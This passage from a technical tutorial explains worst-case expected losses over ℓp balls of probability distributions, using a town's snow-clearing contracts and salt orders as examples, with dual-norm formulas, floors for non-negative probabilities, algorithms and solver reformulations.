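*Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization* (Kumar, Levy and colleagues, 2022) proves the result with a full Lagrangian argument. Its decision-maker maximises value, so the worst shift moves probability away from good outcomes and has the opposite sign. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Derman and colleagues, 2023) gives the shift explicitly and shows that it equals the gradient of the centred dual norm.

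The derivative of the worst-case expectation with respect to one scenario's loss is that scenario's worst-case probability. Under the ℓ2 ball, A's worst distribution gives a severe winter a probability of 0.180, so raising the severe-winter cost from 10 to 11 should raise the worst case by roughly 0.18. Recomputing shows a rise of 0.181, from 3.148 to 3.329. In negotiations, the town should therefore value a clause that cuts €100,000 from the cost of a severe winter at about €18,000, although its value under the nominal distribution would be €10,000.

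### Closed forms for the common norms

The best constant c is the midrange of the losses when q = ∞, their mean when q = 2, and a median when q = 1. With q = ∞, the norm is the largest distance from c to any loss, which is smallest midway between the smallest and largest losses. With q = 2, the mean minimises the sum of squared distances. With q = 1, the norm is the sum of the distances. Moving c slightly to the right increases its distance to every loss on its left and decreases its distance to every loss on its right by the same amount, so the sum is smallest at a median, where the two sides have equal numbers of losses.

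Other exponents have no simple formula, but they need only a one-dimensional search. Kumar et al. (2022) showed that the sum of sign(zᵢ − c)|zᵢ − c|^(q−1) falls steadily as c rises and crosses zero between the smallest and largest losses, so bisection finds the c where the sum is zero. For option A with p = 3, the dual exponent q is 1.5 and the terms are signed square roots of zᵢ − c. The sum is −2.73 at c = 5, so c is too high. It is 1.68 at c = 2.5, so c is too low, and −0.26 at c = 3.75. The search converges to c = 3.6, where the signed roots are in the ratio −3 : −2 : 1 : 4 and sum to zero.

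The table gives the results for option A at ε = 0.1.

| p | q | Best c | Centred dual norm | Its value | Worst-case expected loss | Worst distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∞ | midpoint, 5 | half the range of the losses | 5 | 2.9 | (0.35, 0.3, 0.2, 0.15) |
| 2 | 2 | mean, 4 | Euclidean distance of the losses from their mean | 7.48 | 3.148 | (0.347, 0.273, 0.2, 0.180) |
| 3 | 1.5 | 3.6, by bisection | no simple form | 8.62 | 3.262 | (0.335, 0.257, 0.222, 0.186) |
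| ∞ | 1 | median, anywhere from 2 to 4 | sum of distances to the median | 12 | 3.6 | (0.3, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2) |

For p = 1, the power q − 1 in the formula for the shift is infinite, so the whole shift falls on the scenarios whose costs are farthest from the midpoint. Moving the permitted ε/2 of probability from the lowest-cost scenario to the highest-cost one raises the expected cost by ε/2 times the range. If several scenarios tie for lowest or highest cost, any split of the shift among them gives the same increase.

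For p = ∞, the exponent is zero and only the signs remain, so every scenario with a loss above the median gains probability ε and every one below it loses ε. With an odd number of distinct losses, the middle scenario keeps its nominal probability. If several scenarios share the median loss, they share whatever shift makes the total zero. For losses of (2, 2, 2, 5), the scenario with loss 5 gains ε, and the other three lose a total of ε.

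The gradient that Kumar and Derman's 2023 paper gives for q = 1 can miss the worst case when the number of scenarios is even, because it leaves the probabilities of the two middle scenarios unchanged. For option A, it gives the distribution (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2), with an expected loss of 3.4, but the true worst case is 3.6. The 2022 paper's formula for the norm is correct. It sorts the losses and subtracts the sum of the lower half from the sum of the upper half, which here gives (10 + 4) − (2 + 0) = 12.

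The mean in the ℓ2 row is the unweighted mean of the four losses, 4, not the nominal expected loss, 2.4. The ball counts a change of one percentage point equally in every scenario, however likely the scenario is, so the nominal probabilities do not appear in the penalty. For p = 2, the penalty is ε√n times the unweighted standard deviation of the losses, or 0.1 × 2 × 3.74 for option A.

### Why the exponents are dual

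Clavier, Shi and colleagues, in *Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Lp Norms*, define the dual norm of a vector as its largest inner product with any vector of norm at most 1. Here, the ball limits the size of the shift, and the dual norm of the losses is the most that a shift of size 1 could raise the expected loss if it did not have to sum to zero. The centred dual norm is the most that a shift of size 1 can raise it when the shift must sum to zero. Multiplying by ε gives the largest increase for a shift of size ε.

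This also explains why a small p goes with a large q. An ℓ1 limit applies to the total amount of probability moved, so spreading the shift over many scenarios has no advantage. The worst case moves probability from the scenario with the smallest loss to the one with the largest, and the increase in expected loss depends only on those two extremes, as the ℓ∞ norm does. An ℓ∞ limit applies to each scenario separately, so the worst case shifts every scenario's probability by the full ε. Each loss then contributes in proportion to its distance from the median, and the ℓ1 norm adds up these distances.

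The ℓ2 norm lies between these cases. Squaring penalises large changes more than small ones, so the worst-case distribution shifts several probabilities, and shifts them more where the loss is further from the mean. For option A, the severe winter's loss is 6 above the mean and the mild winter's is 4 below, so their shifts are in the ratio 6 to −4. The hard winter's loss equals the mean, so its probability stays at 0.2.

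Kumar, Derman and colleagues point out that their results carry over from ℓp norms to any norm when each state and action has its own ball. In place of the ℓq norm, one maximises v·z over all shifts v that sum to zero and have norm at most 1. This maximum equals the smallest dual norm of z − c over constants c, so a planner needs to know only the dual of the chosen norm.

### Best cases and known probabilities

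An ℓp ball is symmetric, so reversing the worst shift gives the best one. The lowest expected loss in the ball is therefore ŵ·z minus the same penalty, as long as the reversed shift also leaves every probability non-negative. Under the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.1, option A's expected loss ranges from 1.652 to 3.148. Kumar and colleagues' 2022 paper uses the optimistic (lowest) expected loss for exploration, where an agent tries actions that might turn out well in order to learn from them.

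The formula also works when some probabilities are known. The shift is zero in those scenarios, so they contribute nothing to v·z or to the sum-to-zero condition, and the planner can drop them and compute the centred dual norm of the remaining losses. For example, fixing the probability of a mild winter leaves losses of (2, 4, 10). This reduces the half-range from 5 to 4, so A's penalty under an ℓ1 ball falls by a fifth.

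In the 2022 paper, this adjustment is for *forbidden transitions*, moves known to be impossible, such as a robot on a grid jumping two squares at once. The paper's general formula replaces the values of the forbidden states with zeros, but its half-range example correctly leaves those states out. In the snow example, the mild winter's loss is already zero, so replacing it with zero would leave the half-range at 5.

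### Where the result comes from

The use of dual norms in this way comes from robust linear programming. Consider a constraint a·x ≤ b whose coefficients a are uncertain but lie within a distance Δ of an estimate â. The constraint holds for every such a exactly when

â·x + Δ‖x‖* ≤ b,

where ‖·‖* is the dual of the norm that measures the distance. Bertsimas, Pachamanova and Sim (2004), in *Robust linear optimization under general norms*, characterised such robust constraints for an arbitrary norm, which brought several earlier approaches under one theorem. They also gave guarantees on how often a solution would violate its constraints if the coefficients were random, whatever the dependence between them.

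To apply the theorem to expected losses, we treat the probabilities w as the uncertain coefficients and the losses z as x. The requirement that an option's expected loss be at most t for every w in the ball then becomes ŵ·z + ε‖z‖* ≤ t. This is the uncentred bound, because the theorem does not fix the sum of the coefficients. Probabilities must sum to 1, so we also need to subtract c from each loss before taking the dual norm.

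Research on *Markov decision processes* contained the same omission, which was later corrected. A Markov decision process is a model of repeated decisions in which each pair of a state and an action has its own probability distribution over next states. Derman, Geist and Mannor showed in 2021 that planning for the worst model within a ball is equivalent to ordinary planning with a penalty. In their version, which *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Derman, Men and colleagues, 2023) later extended, the part of the penalty due to uncertain transitions contains ‖v‖, the uncentred norm of the vector of state values, because the set of possible errors limits the norm of the error but does not require it to sum to zero.

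Kumar, Levy and colleagues objected in 2022 that most members of such a set are not transition probabilities, because their entries do not sum to one. Requiring the entries to sum to one replaced the norm of the values with its centred counterpart. They restated the correction in *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023).

The uncentred result remains correct for the larger set of errors, and for real distributions it is a valid but cautious bound. How cautious it is depends on the overall level of the values, which is unrelated to uncertainty. If a process has 100 states, half with value 49 and half with value 51, the centred ℓ2 norm is 10 and the uncentred norm is about 500, so the uncentred penalty is about fifty times too large. Derman and colleagues also have to cap the radius to guarantee that their iterative method converges, and under the ℓ2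 norm the cap tightens as the number of states grows. The centred version does not need a cap to guarantee convergence.

In the snow example, the two bounds can rank the options differently. The table compares them at ε = 0.1. For each norm, the second column gives the uncentred bound.

| | p = 1, exact | p = 1, uncentred | p = 2, exact | p = 2, uncentred | p = ∞, exact | p = ∞, uncentred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
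| A: own crew | 2.9 | 3.4 | 3.148 | 3.495 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| B: fixed price | 3 | 3.3 | 3 | 3.6 | 3 | 4.2 |
| C: retainer | 2.65 | 3.0 | 2.745 | 3.148 | 2.9 | 3.7 |

C is best in every column. If the contractor withdrew it, a planner using the uncentred bound with p = 2 would choose A over B, although B's cost is certain and A's worst-case expected loss is higher. This mistake also depends on which costs the planners count. If they included a regular budget of €2 million in every option's cost, A's uncentred ℓ2 penalty would rise from 1.10 to 4.86, while its centred penalty would stay at 0.75.

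Later papers use the centred form under several names. Kumar and colleagues call it the q-variance, although for q = 2 it is a square root and behaves like a standard deviation. Clavier and colleagues call it the dual span seminorm and describe it as a measure of the dispersion of the values. It is a *seminorm* rather than a norm because it is zero for every constant vector, not only the zero vector. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) call it the generalized standard deviation in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes*.

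The remaining condition is that probabilities cannot be negative. The 2022 and 2025 papers assume a radius small enough for this to hold automatically. Kumar, Derman and colleagues say that in practice they generally ignore the condition, and accept that the set may then include "absurd models" and make the resulting policies too cautious. They consider the larger set appropriate for learning methods that never build an explicit model of the transition probabilities. The town has only four probabilities to check. With ε = 0.1, the worst distributions for A and C give every winter a probability of at least 0.15, so the condition holds.

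## Computing the exact worst case and the robust decision

Suppose the planners trust their probabilities so little that they choose an ℓ1 radius of 1. The dual-norm formula then gives option A a worst-case expected loss of 2.4 + 1 × 5 = 7.4. Reaching that figure would require moving a probability of 0.5 from mild winters to severe ones, but mild winters have a probability of only 0.4, so the resulting vector, (−0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.6), is not a probability distribution. The true worst case moves 0.4 from mild winters and 0.1 from ordinary ones to severe ones, which gives w = (0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.6) and an expected loss of 7.2.

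The formula is exact up to a radius that depends on the nominal probabilities of the low-loss scenarios, because the worst case moves probability away from them. The table gives this radius for option A, for the ski resort with the reverse losses, and for any losses on the four winters.

| Losses | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 0.8 | 0.748 | 0.3 |
| Ski resort | 0.2 | 0.187 | 0.1 |
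| Any losses | 0.2 | 0.115 | 0.1 |

The p = 2 entry in the last row comes from a condition that Philpott, de Matos and Kapelevich (2018) prove in *Distributionally robust SDDP*. With n scenarios, the formula is exact for every loss vector if ε is at most √(n/(n − 1)) times the smallest nominal probability.

A town with four kinds of winter will probably stay within these limits, but a planner who treats every historical record as a separate scenario probably will not. With a thousand equally likely records, the guarantee for arbitrary losses holds only up to a radius of 0.002 for p = 1 and about 0.001 for p = 2. An ℓ1 radius of 0.002 allows only 0.1 percentage points of probability to move.

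### Raising the lowest losses to a floor

The exact worst case has a dual form that differs from the earlier formula in one respect. It replaces the losses z by a vector t that is at least as large in every scenario, and chooses t as well as c:

worst-case expectation = the minimum over constants c and vectors t ≥ z of ŵ·t + ε‖t − c‖q.

To see that the right-hand side is an upper bound, take any distribution w in the ball, and write v = w − ŵ as before. Then

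w·z ≤ w·t = ŵ·t + v·(t − c) ≤ ŵ·t + ε‖t − c‖q.

The first step holds because w has no negative entries, so larger losses cannot lower the expected loss. The remaining steps repeat the earlier derivation with t in place of z. That derivation did not use the first step, so it did not exclude negative probabilities.

The smallest upper bound equals the worst case by strong duality, the theorem that a convex problem and its dual have the same value under mild conditions. Here it is enough that ŵ lies strictly inside the ℓp ball, as it does for any positive radius.

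For option A with p = 1 and ε = 1, the vector t = (2, 2, 4, 10) has nominal expectation 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.8 + 1.0 = 3.2 and half its range is 4, so the bound is 3.2 + 4 = 7.2. The distribution (0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.6) attains this bound, so both t and the distribution are optimal.

Raising the loss in mild winters by one unit adds 0.4, the nominal probability of a mild winter, to the nominal expectation and cuts the penalty by ε/2 = 0.5. The sum of the expectation and the penalty therefore falls until the mild loss reaches 2. Above 2, the loss in ordinary winters has to rise too, which adds 0.7 per unit to the expectation while the penalty still falls by 0.5, so the floor is 2. For p = 1, the floor is always the loss at which the cumulative nominal probability, counted from the lowest loss upwards, first reaches ε/2.

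For other norms the floor differs between scenarios. When the worst distribution empties scenario i, the shift there is −ŵᵢ, and equality in Hölder's inequality then fixes how far tᵢ lies below c. For finite p the result is

tᵢ = max(zᵢ, c − λŵᵢ^(p−1)), with λ = ‖t − c‖q / ε^(p−1).

A scenario with a higher nominal probability has a lower floor, because reducing its probability to zero uses more of the radius. At p = 1 the power is zero, so every scenario has the same floor c − λ. At p = ∞ the rule raises a loss below c to c if the scenario's nominal probability is less than ε, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The table applies the rule to option A at radii where the earlier formula fails.

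| p | ε | Formula without the floor | Exact worst case | Worst distribution | Losses after raising (t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7.4 | 7.2 | (0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | (2, 2, 4, 10) |
| 2 | 1 | 9.883 | 9.715 | (0, 0, 0.048, 0.952) | (2.52, 3.12, 4, 10) |
| 3 | 0.8 | 9.294 | 9.096 | (0, 0, 0.151, 0.849) | (2.32, 3.07, 4, 10) |
| ∞ | 0.4 | 7.2 | 7.0 | (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5) | (0, 4, 4, 10) |

In the last row the ordinary winter rises to 4 and the mild winter stays at 0, although the mild winter is cheaper. Mild winters have a nominal probability of exactly 0.4, so the full shift of 0.4 lowers their probability to zero without making it negative.

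Clavier and colleagues prove the dual for general smooth norms. They work with rewards, so their version caps high values, while the one here raises low losses. They find that two numbers, corresponding to c and λ, determine the cap, and that for the ℓ1 norm the cap is a single number shared by all states. Computing the exact worst case requires the extra optimisation. *Towards Minimax Optimality of Model-based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that robust planning over many steps no longer has a closed form once the set contains only distributions.

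### A bonus for mild winters

The formula without the floor errs on the side of caution here, overestimating by 0.2, but it can also rank options wrongly, even when one is plainly worse.

Let option A′ be the town's own crew plus a promised €200,000 bonus for them in every mild winter. Its losses are (2, 2, 4, 10), against (0, 2, 4, 10) for A, so it costs more in mild winters and the same in all others. With p = 1 and ε = 1, the uncorrected formula still gives A′ a score of 3.2 + 4 = 7.2 and A a score of 7.4, so minimising the score selects A′.

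The negative probability causes this. A scenario's worst-case probability is the rate at which the score rises with that scenario's loss. Without the floor, this rate is −0.1 for mild winters, so each extra €100,000 spent in them lowers the score by 0.1. The planners could therefore improve A's score by wasting money in mild winters, until a mild winter costs as much as an ordinary one.

With the floor, A and A′ both score 7.2, because the worst distribution for both gives mild winters zero probability. The tie is correct, but it doesn't help the planners choose between a sensible option and a wasteful one. *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog, 2015) describes a remedy by Iancu and Trichakis. After finding the best worst-case value, their method solves a second problem that minimises the loss in a less extreme case, such as the nominal one, while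 keeping the worst case at its optimum. The nominal expected loss is 2.4 for A and 3.2 for A′, so the second problem selects A. Such ties are common at large radii, and a solver that stops at the first optimum may return either option.

The error grows with the number of records. Suppose there are a thousand equally likely records and the ℓ1 radius is 0.1, which allows 0.05 of probability to move. The true worst case removes all the probability from the fifty best records. The uncorrected formula takes the full 0.05 from the best record, which has a probability of only 0.001. The penalty then depends on one unusually good outcome, perhaps a recording error, and making that outcome worse improves an option's score.

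### Finding the worst distribution

The search for an option's worst distribution has short exact algorithms, and the one to use depends on p.

For p = 1:

1. Sort the scenarios by loss.
2. Add ε/2 of probability to the scenario with the highest loss, or as much as brings it to 1.
3. Remove the same amount from the scenario with the lowest loss. If that empties it, take the rest from the next lowest, and so on.

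For option A at ε = 1, the severe winter gains 0.5, the mild winter loses its 0.4, and the ordinary winter loses 0.1.

For p = ∞, each probability has its own limits:

1. Set every scenario to its lower limit, which is ŵᵢ − ε or zero, whichever is larger.
2. Hand out the missing probability, starting with the highest loss and filling each scenario to its upper limit of ŵᵢ + ε (or 1) before moving to the next.

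At ε = 0.4, all four lower limits are zero. The worst-case distribution assigns probability 0.5 to the severe winter, which is its upper limit, and the remaining 0.5 to the hard winter. The expected loss is then 7.0.

Sorting takes most of the time in both methods, so their running time grows like n log n. Adam and Mácha (2019) give code for both in *Projections onto the canonical simplex with additional linear inequalities*. Their code adds probability to the scenarios with the lowest values, so a planner who works with losses has to reverse the sorting order.

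For p = 2, the closed form is still useful, because a planner can apply it repeatedly:

1. Check whether the distribution with all its probability on the highest loss lies in the ball. If it does, the worst case is that loss.
2. Compute the shift from the formula for the ℓ2 norm, ignoring the signs of the probabilities.
3. Set any probability that comes out negative to zero, and drop those scenarios.
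4. Recompute the shift on the scenarios that remain, with the part of the radius that is left. Repeat until no probability is negative.

Let a be the total nominal probability of the dropped scenarios, b² the squared radius minus the sum of their squared nominal probabilities, and k the number of scenarios left, with mean loss m. Each remaining scenario then changes by

a/k + √(b² − a²/k) × (zᵢ − m) / ‖z − m‖2,

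where the norm runs over the remaining scenarios. The first term spreads the freed probability evenly, and the second tilts it towards high losses. Philpott and colleagues derive this formula. For option A at ε = 1, the process takes three rounds.

| Round | Mild | Ordinary | Hard | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.135 | 0.033 | 0.2 | 0.902 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.069 | 0.132 | 0.936 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.048 | 0.952 |

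The ordinary winter has a positive probability in the first round and a negative one in the second, so setting the negative entries of the first answer to zero and rescaling is not enough. Dropping a scenario permanently is safe, however, because each round raises c and lowers λ, which would push a probability that is already negative further below zero.

Each round takes one pass through the n scenarios, but in a bad case there can be nearly as many rounds as scenarios, so the running time grows like n². When all nominal probabilities are equal, the scenarios drop out in order of their losses, so one sort is enough. *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (2016) combines that sort with a binary search, and its running time is proportional to n log n plus a small term for accuracy. With unequal probabilities the order can differ, because a low-loss scenario with a high nominal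 probability may drop out after a higher-loss one with a low nominal probability. Adam and Mácha handle this case by solving for the two multipliers with Newton's method.

For any other p above 1, the planner can search for the multipliers directly:

1. Guess λ.
2. For that λ, find the c at which the probabilities wᵢ = max(0, ŵᵢ + sign(zᵢ − c) × (|zᵢ − c|/λ)^(1/(p−1))) add up to 1. The sum falls as c rises, so bisection works.
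3. Compare ‖w − ŵ‖p with ε. If the distance is too large, raise λ, and if it is too small, lower it. The distance falls as λ rises, so bisection works here too.

With forty halvings in each search, which is enough for about twelve digits, the method makes 1,600 passes through the scenarios.

Computing time is rarely an obstacle. Adam and Mácha timed their methods on random problems with a thousand to a million scenarios. From their fitted curves, a million scenarios take about 0.2 seconds with p = 1, 0.5 seconds with p = ∞ and 0.8 seconds with p = 2. An earlier ℓ2 method with quadratic running time takes about 1.7 seconds for ten thousand scenarios, also estimated from a fit, while theirs takes less than 0.01 seconds. The commercial solver CPLEX was also slower than their methods, though its running time seemed to grow linearly with the number of scenarios.

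Faster methods matter most when the same subproblem recurs many times, as in planning over several steps. For a problem with S states and A actions, *Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2020) gives an ℓ1 method whose running time per update grows roughly like S²A log(SA). The worst-case bound for a general linear-programming solver on the same update is S^4.5 A^4.5.

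### Choosing among a continuum of options

With three contracts, the planners can compute three worst cases and compare them. Many decisions involve quantities, however, and then the planners cannot list the options. In such problems the loss in each scenario is a function zᵢ(x) of the decision x, and the dual lets one solver choose the decision and evaluate its worst case at the same time:

minimise ŵ·t + ε‖t − c‖q over x, c and t, subject to tᵢ ≥ zᵢ(x) for every scenario.

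Gorissen and colleagues describe a general method that writes the worst case as an inner maximisation, replaces it with its dual minimisation, and then drops the inner "minimise". The last step is valid because the outer problem is also a minimisation, so c and t can be minimised together with the decision.

If each zᵢ is convex in x, the problem is convex, so any local minimum is global. Substituting z(x) for t can make the problem nonconvex, because the uncorrected formula can put a negative weight on a scenario. A negative weight makes a convex loss concave, which can create several local minima. With t, the weights are worst-case probabilities, which are never negative. If the losses are linear in x, the uncorrected problem is also convex, but its answer is still wrong whenever the floor matters.

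The type of program depends on the norm. The table assumes losses that are linear in x, or the maximum of several linear functions.

| p | How the norm of t − c enters | Type of program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One variable s, with −s ≤ tᵢ − c ≤ s for every i | Linear |
| ∞ | One variable sᵢ per scenario, with −sᵢ ≤ tᵢ − c ≤ sᵢ, and the sum of the sᵢ in the objective | Linear |
| 2 | One constraint, ‖t − c‖2 ≤ s | Second-order cone |
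| Any other | Variables rᵢ that add up to s, with \|tᵢ − c\|^q ≤ rᵢ s^(q−1) | Power cone |

In the last row, summing the constraints over the scenarios gives ‖t − c‖q^q ≤ s^q, as required. Some solvers accept power cones directly. For the others, Blanco, Magron and Martínez-Antón (2025), in *On the Complexity of p-Order Cone Programs*, review how to rewrite a rational exponent as a set of second-order cones. An exponent a/b in lowest terms needs about log₂ a small cones per scenario, rounded up. For p = 3 the dual exponent is 3/2, so each scenario needs two: u² ≤ rᵢy and y² ≤ us, where u stands for |tᵢ − c| and y is an extra variable.

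Blanco and colleagues also bound the computation needed to decide exactly whether such a problem has a solution. Their bounds grow exponentially with the problem's size, even for p = 2. Practical solvers avoid this growth by accepting a small error. For p = 2, the running time of an interior-point method, the standard technique, is polynomial in the problem's size and grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy.

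Suppose the town must order road salt in autumn at €100 a tonne. If it runs out, it buys more at €300 a tonne, and leftover salt has no value. The four winters need 200, 400, 600 and 1,000 tonnes. An order of x tonnes costs 100x euros plus 300 euros for every tonne short, and this cost is convex in x. With p = 1 the problem is a linear program with seven variables and, apart from x ≥ 0, sixteen constraints. The table shows four possible orders at a radius of 0.2.

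| Order | Nominal expected cost | Worst-case expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tonnes | €86,000 | €110,000 |
| 400 tonnes | €70,000 | €88,000 |
| 600 tonnes | €72,000 | €84,000 |
| 1,000 tonnes | €100,000 | €100,000 |

The optimal order is 400 tonnes under the nominal distribution and 600 tonnes in the robust problem. Ordering 600 tonnes instead of 400 costs the town an extra €2,000 on average if ŵ is right and saves it €4,000 on average if the worst distribution is right. An order of 400 tonnes stays optimal up to a radius of about 0.067, and 600 tonnes is optimal from there to about 0.467. Beyond that, the optimal order is enough for a severe winter.

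Extra knowledge about the probabilities can be added to the program in the same way as the floor. Suppose the planners are sure that a severe winter has a probability of at most 0.15. They introduce a multiplier η ≥ 0 for that limit, add 0.15η to the objective, and relax the severe winter's constraint from t₄ ≥ z₄ to t₄ ≥ z₄ − η. For option A with p = 1 and ε = 0.2, the optimal η is 6. The raised losses are then (0, 2, 4, 4), and the worst case is 1.8 + 0.4 + 0.9 = 3.1, down from 3.4. The worst-case distribution is (0.3, 0.3, 0.25, 0.15), in which the probability that can no longer go to severe winters goes to hard ones. Any linear limit on the probabilities can be added this way, with one new variable.

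Engineers use the same technique when the uncertain quantities are physical. *Decision-calibrated prediction sets for robust power system operations* (2026) applies it to constraints on an electricity network that must hold for every forecast error in a p-norm set. The paper also covers sets that combine a p-norm ball with upper and lower limits on each error. Requiring probabilities to be non-negative is a special case with only lower limits.

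### Adding distributions one at a time

For large problems, a planner may prefer not to write out the dual. A *cutting-plane* method works with a short list of distributions and extends it as needed:

1. Start with a list that contains only ŵ.
2. Find the decision with the lowest worst-case expected loss over the list.
3. Use the algorithms above to find the worst distribution in the whole ball for that decision.
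4. If its expected loss is no higher than the value from step 2, stop. Otherwise add the distribution to the list and go back to step 2.

The value in step 2 is a lower bound on the true optimum, because the list leaves out most of the ball. The value in step 3 is an upper bound, because it is the true worst case of a decision the planner could take. The planner can stop when the two are close enough.

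In the salt example with ε = 0.2, the first round gives an order of 400 tonnes, with bounds of €70,000 and €88,000. The worst distribution for that order is (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2). After adding this distribution to the list, the second round gives an order of 600 tonnes at €84,000. No distribution in the ball makes that order more expensive, so the method stops.

Gorissen and colleagues report that this approach often converges in a few rounds and can outperform the reformulation even when the set has flat sides, as the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls do. Each round keeps the structure of the original problem, which helps when the planner already has a good solver for the version with known probabilities.

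A variant adds straight-line approximations of the losses. Philpott and colleagues show that averaging the slopes of the scenario losses at the current decision, using the worst distribution, gives a valid slope for the worst-case expectation, meaning that the line through the current point with that slope never lies above the true function. Their proof needs non-negative probabilities. A negative probability would reverse the inequality for its scenario, and the line could then rule out the best decision.

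Cutting planes seem to suit whole-number decisions, such as how many ploughs to buy, better than the dual reformulation does. *A Primal Perspective on Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) compares the two approaches on ambiguity sets based on moments and on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to travel between outcomes. With an ℓ1 version of that distance, the reformulation was competitive when the variables were continuous but hard to solve when they were all integers. With an ℓ2 version, the reformulation often ran out of time, as did a method that repeatedly solved for outcomes and probabilities together. A method that solved for them separately was more stable. An ℓp ball on a fixed list of scenarios has a much easier subproblem than any in the comparison, because the outcomes are already known. The results are therefore only indirect evidence for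 trying cutting planes first when the decision is an integer.

*Splitting Algorithms for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Briceño-Arias, López-Rivera and Vilches, 2024) gives another method for problems with very many scenarios and losses that are linear in the decision. The method alternates between simple steps for the separate parts of the problem.

### The radii at which the town changes its mind

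The town can now find its best option for every radius. Where the simple formula is exact, each worst case is a straight line in ε, so the best option changes where two lines cross. For example, with p = 2, the lines for A and C, 2.4 + 7.48ε and 2.5 + 2.45ε, cross at ε = 0.1/5.03, or about 0.020. The last column gives the radius at which the town should switch from A to B if the contractor withdraws C.

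| p | A to C | C to B | A to B, without C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.029 | 0.333 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.204 | 0.080 |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.176 | 0.070 |
| ∞ | 0.0125 | 0.125 | 0.05 |

The simple formula is exact at each of these radii because the floor doesn't affect the worst distributions for A and C. In those distributions, every winter has a probability that is either at least 0.17 or within a few points of its nominal value.

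The same ε allows different shifts under different norms, so the radii in different rows are not directly comparable. Dividing ε by 2^(1/p) gives a common scale, the most probability that can move from one type of winter to another while the other two stay fixed. On that scale, the switch from A to C comes at 1.4 percentage points for p = 1, 2 and 3 and at 1.25 for p = ∞. The switch from C to B comes at 16.7 points for p = 1, 14.4 for p = 2, 14.0 for p = 3 and 12.5 for p = ∞. It comes earlier under the ℓ∞ norm because that ball can move probability from ordinary winters to hard ones while also moving it from mild winters to severe ones, so C's worst case rises faster.

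If the town can divide its streets between its own crew and the contractor, and costs scale with the share of the streets, the switch from A to C can be gradual under the ℓ2 norm. A mixture is best for radii between 0.0197 and 0.0204, because the two options' losses do not rise in exactly the same proportions across the winters and so partly offset each other. Under the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms there is no such interval, because the four winters have the same order of loss under A and C. The same distribution is therefore worst for both options, and the worst case of a mixture is the weighted average of their worst cases.

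## Choosing the norm and what it measures

The norm determines which errors in the probabilities count as equally large, so a radius of 0.1 means something different under each norm. The table shows the largest possible increase in an event's probability at that radius for the town's four winters.

| Norm | One kind of winter, such as severe | Two kinds together, such as hard or severe |
|---|---|---|
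| ℓ1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| ℓ2 | 0.087 | 0.1 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Under the ℓ1 norm, the probability of any event can change by at most ε/2, because that is the most probability that can move in total. Under the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, small errors in several scenarios can add up to a larger change. For example, with a hundred equally likely scenarios and a radius of 0.01, the probability of a group of fifty can rise by 0.005 under the ℓ1 norm and by 0.05 under the ℓ2 norm. Under the ℓ∞ norm it can rise by 0.5, from 0.5 to 1.

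The ℓp norm of a given change never increases with p, so at the same ε a larger p gives a larger ball and a worst case at least as high. But the planners can also change the radius, so this doesn't make one norm more cautious than another. Suppose they set each radius so that the probability of a severe winter can rise by at most 0.1. The radii are then 0.2, 0.115 and 0.1 for p = 1, 2 and ∞, and option A's worst-case expected losses are 3.4, 3.26 and 3.6. The ℓ2 ball gives the lowest loss. It allows the full rise of 0.1 only if the probability comes equally from the other three winters, whereas the ℓ1 ball allows all of it to come from mild ones.

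The ℓ1 norm suits a planner who can say that no event's probability is off by more than a few points. The ℓ∞ norm suits a planner who has a separate range for each scenario and no reason to think that the errors will offset each other. An ℓ2 bound is harder to put into words. Its main attraction is that the ball has no flat sides or corners, so the worst-case distribution changes gradually with the losses instead of jumping from one scenario to another.

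### The ℓ1 worst case in two parts

With δ = ε/2, the worst case over an ℓ1 ball is

δ × (the highest loss) + the expected loss that remains after removing probability δ from the lowest losses.

This follows from the algorithm for p = 1, which adds probability δ to the scenario with the highest loss and takes the same amount from those with the lowest losses.

For option A at ε = 1, δ is 0.5. Removing the lowest-loss half of the probability leaves none on the mild winters and takes 0.1 from the ordinary ones. The remaining probability contributes 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.2, and the half moved to the highest loss contributes 0.5 × 10 = 5, for a total of 7.2. Unlike the half-range formula, this one needs no separate correction for negative probabilities.

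The remainder, 2.2, is half of 4.4, the average loss in the worst half of outcomes. Such an average is called the *conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR). The ℓ1 worst case is (1 − δ) times the CVaR of the worst 1 − δ of outcomes, plus δ times the maximum. Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, explain the two terms as two kinds of contamination that the ℓ1 ball allows at once. Deleting low-loss probability and rescaling the rest gives the CVaR alone. Adding probability at the worst outcome and scaling everything else down gives the worst case over Huber's contamination set. For option A with δ = 0.1, the worst-case expected loss is 2.67 with deletion, 3.16 with addition and 3.4 with the ℓ1 ball.

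Deletion suits a planner who suspects that a tenth of the records are spurious, and addition suits one who thinks that a tenth of future winters will be unlike the recorded ones. A planner with only one of these concerns can use the smaller set that matches it.

### Splitting a scenario

The planners could have listed five kinds of winter by splitting severe winters into those that start early and those that start late. If each of these two has probability 0.05 and a loss of 10, the problem is unchanged. At ε = 0.1, the ℓ1 penalty stays at 0.5 because the highest and lowest losses are the same, but the ℓ2 penalty rises from 0.748 to 0.921 and the ℓ∞ penalty from 1.2 to 1.8.

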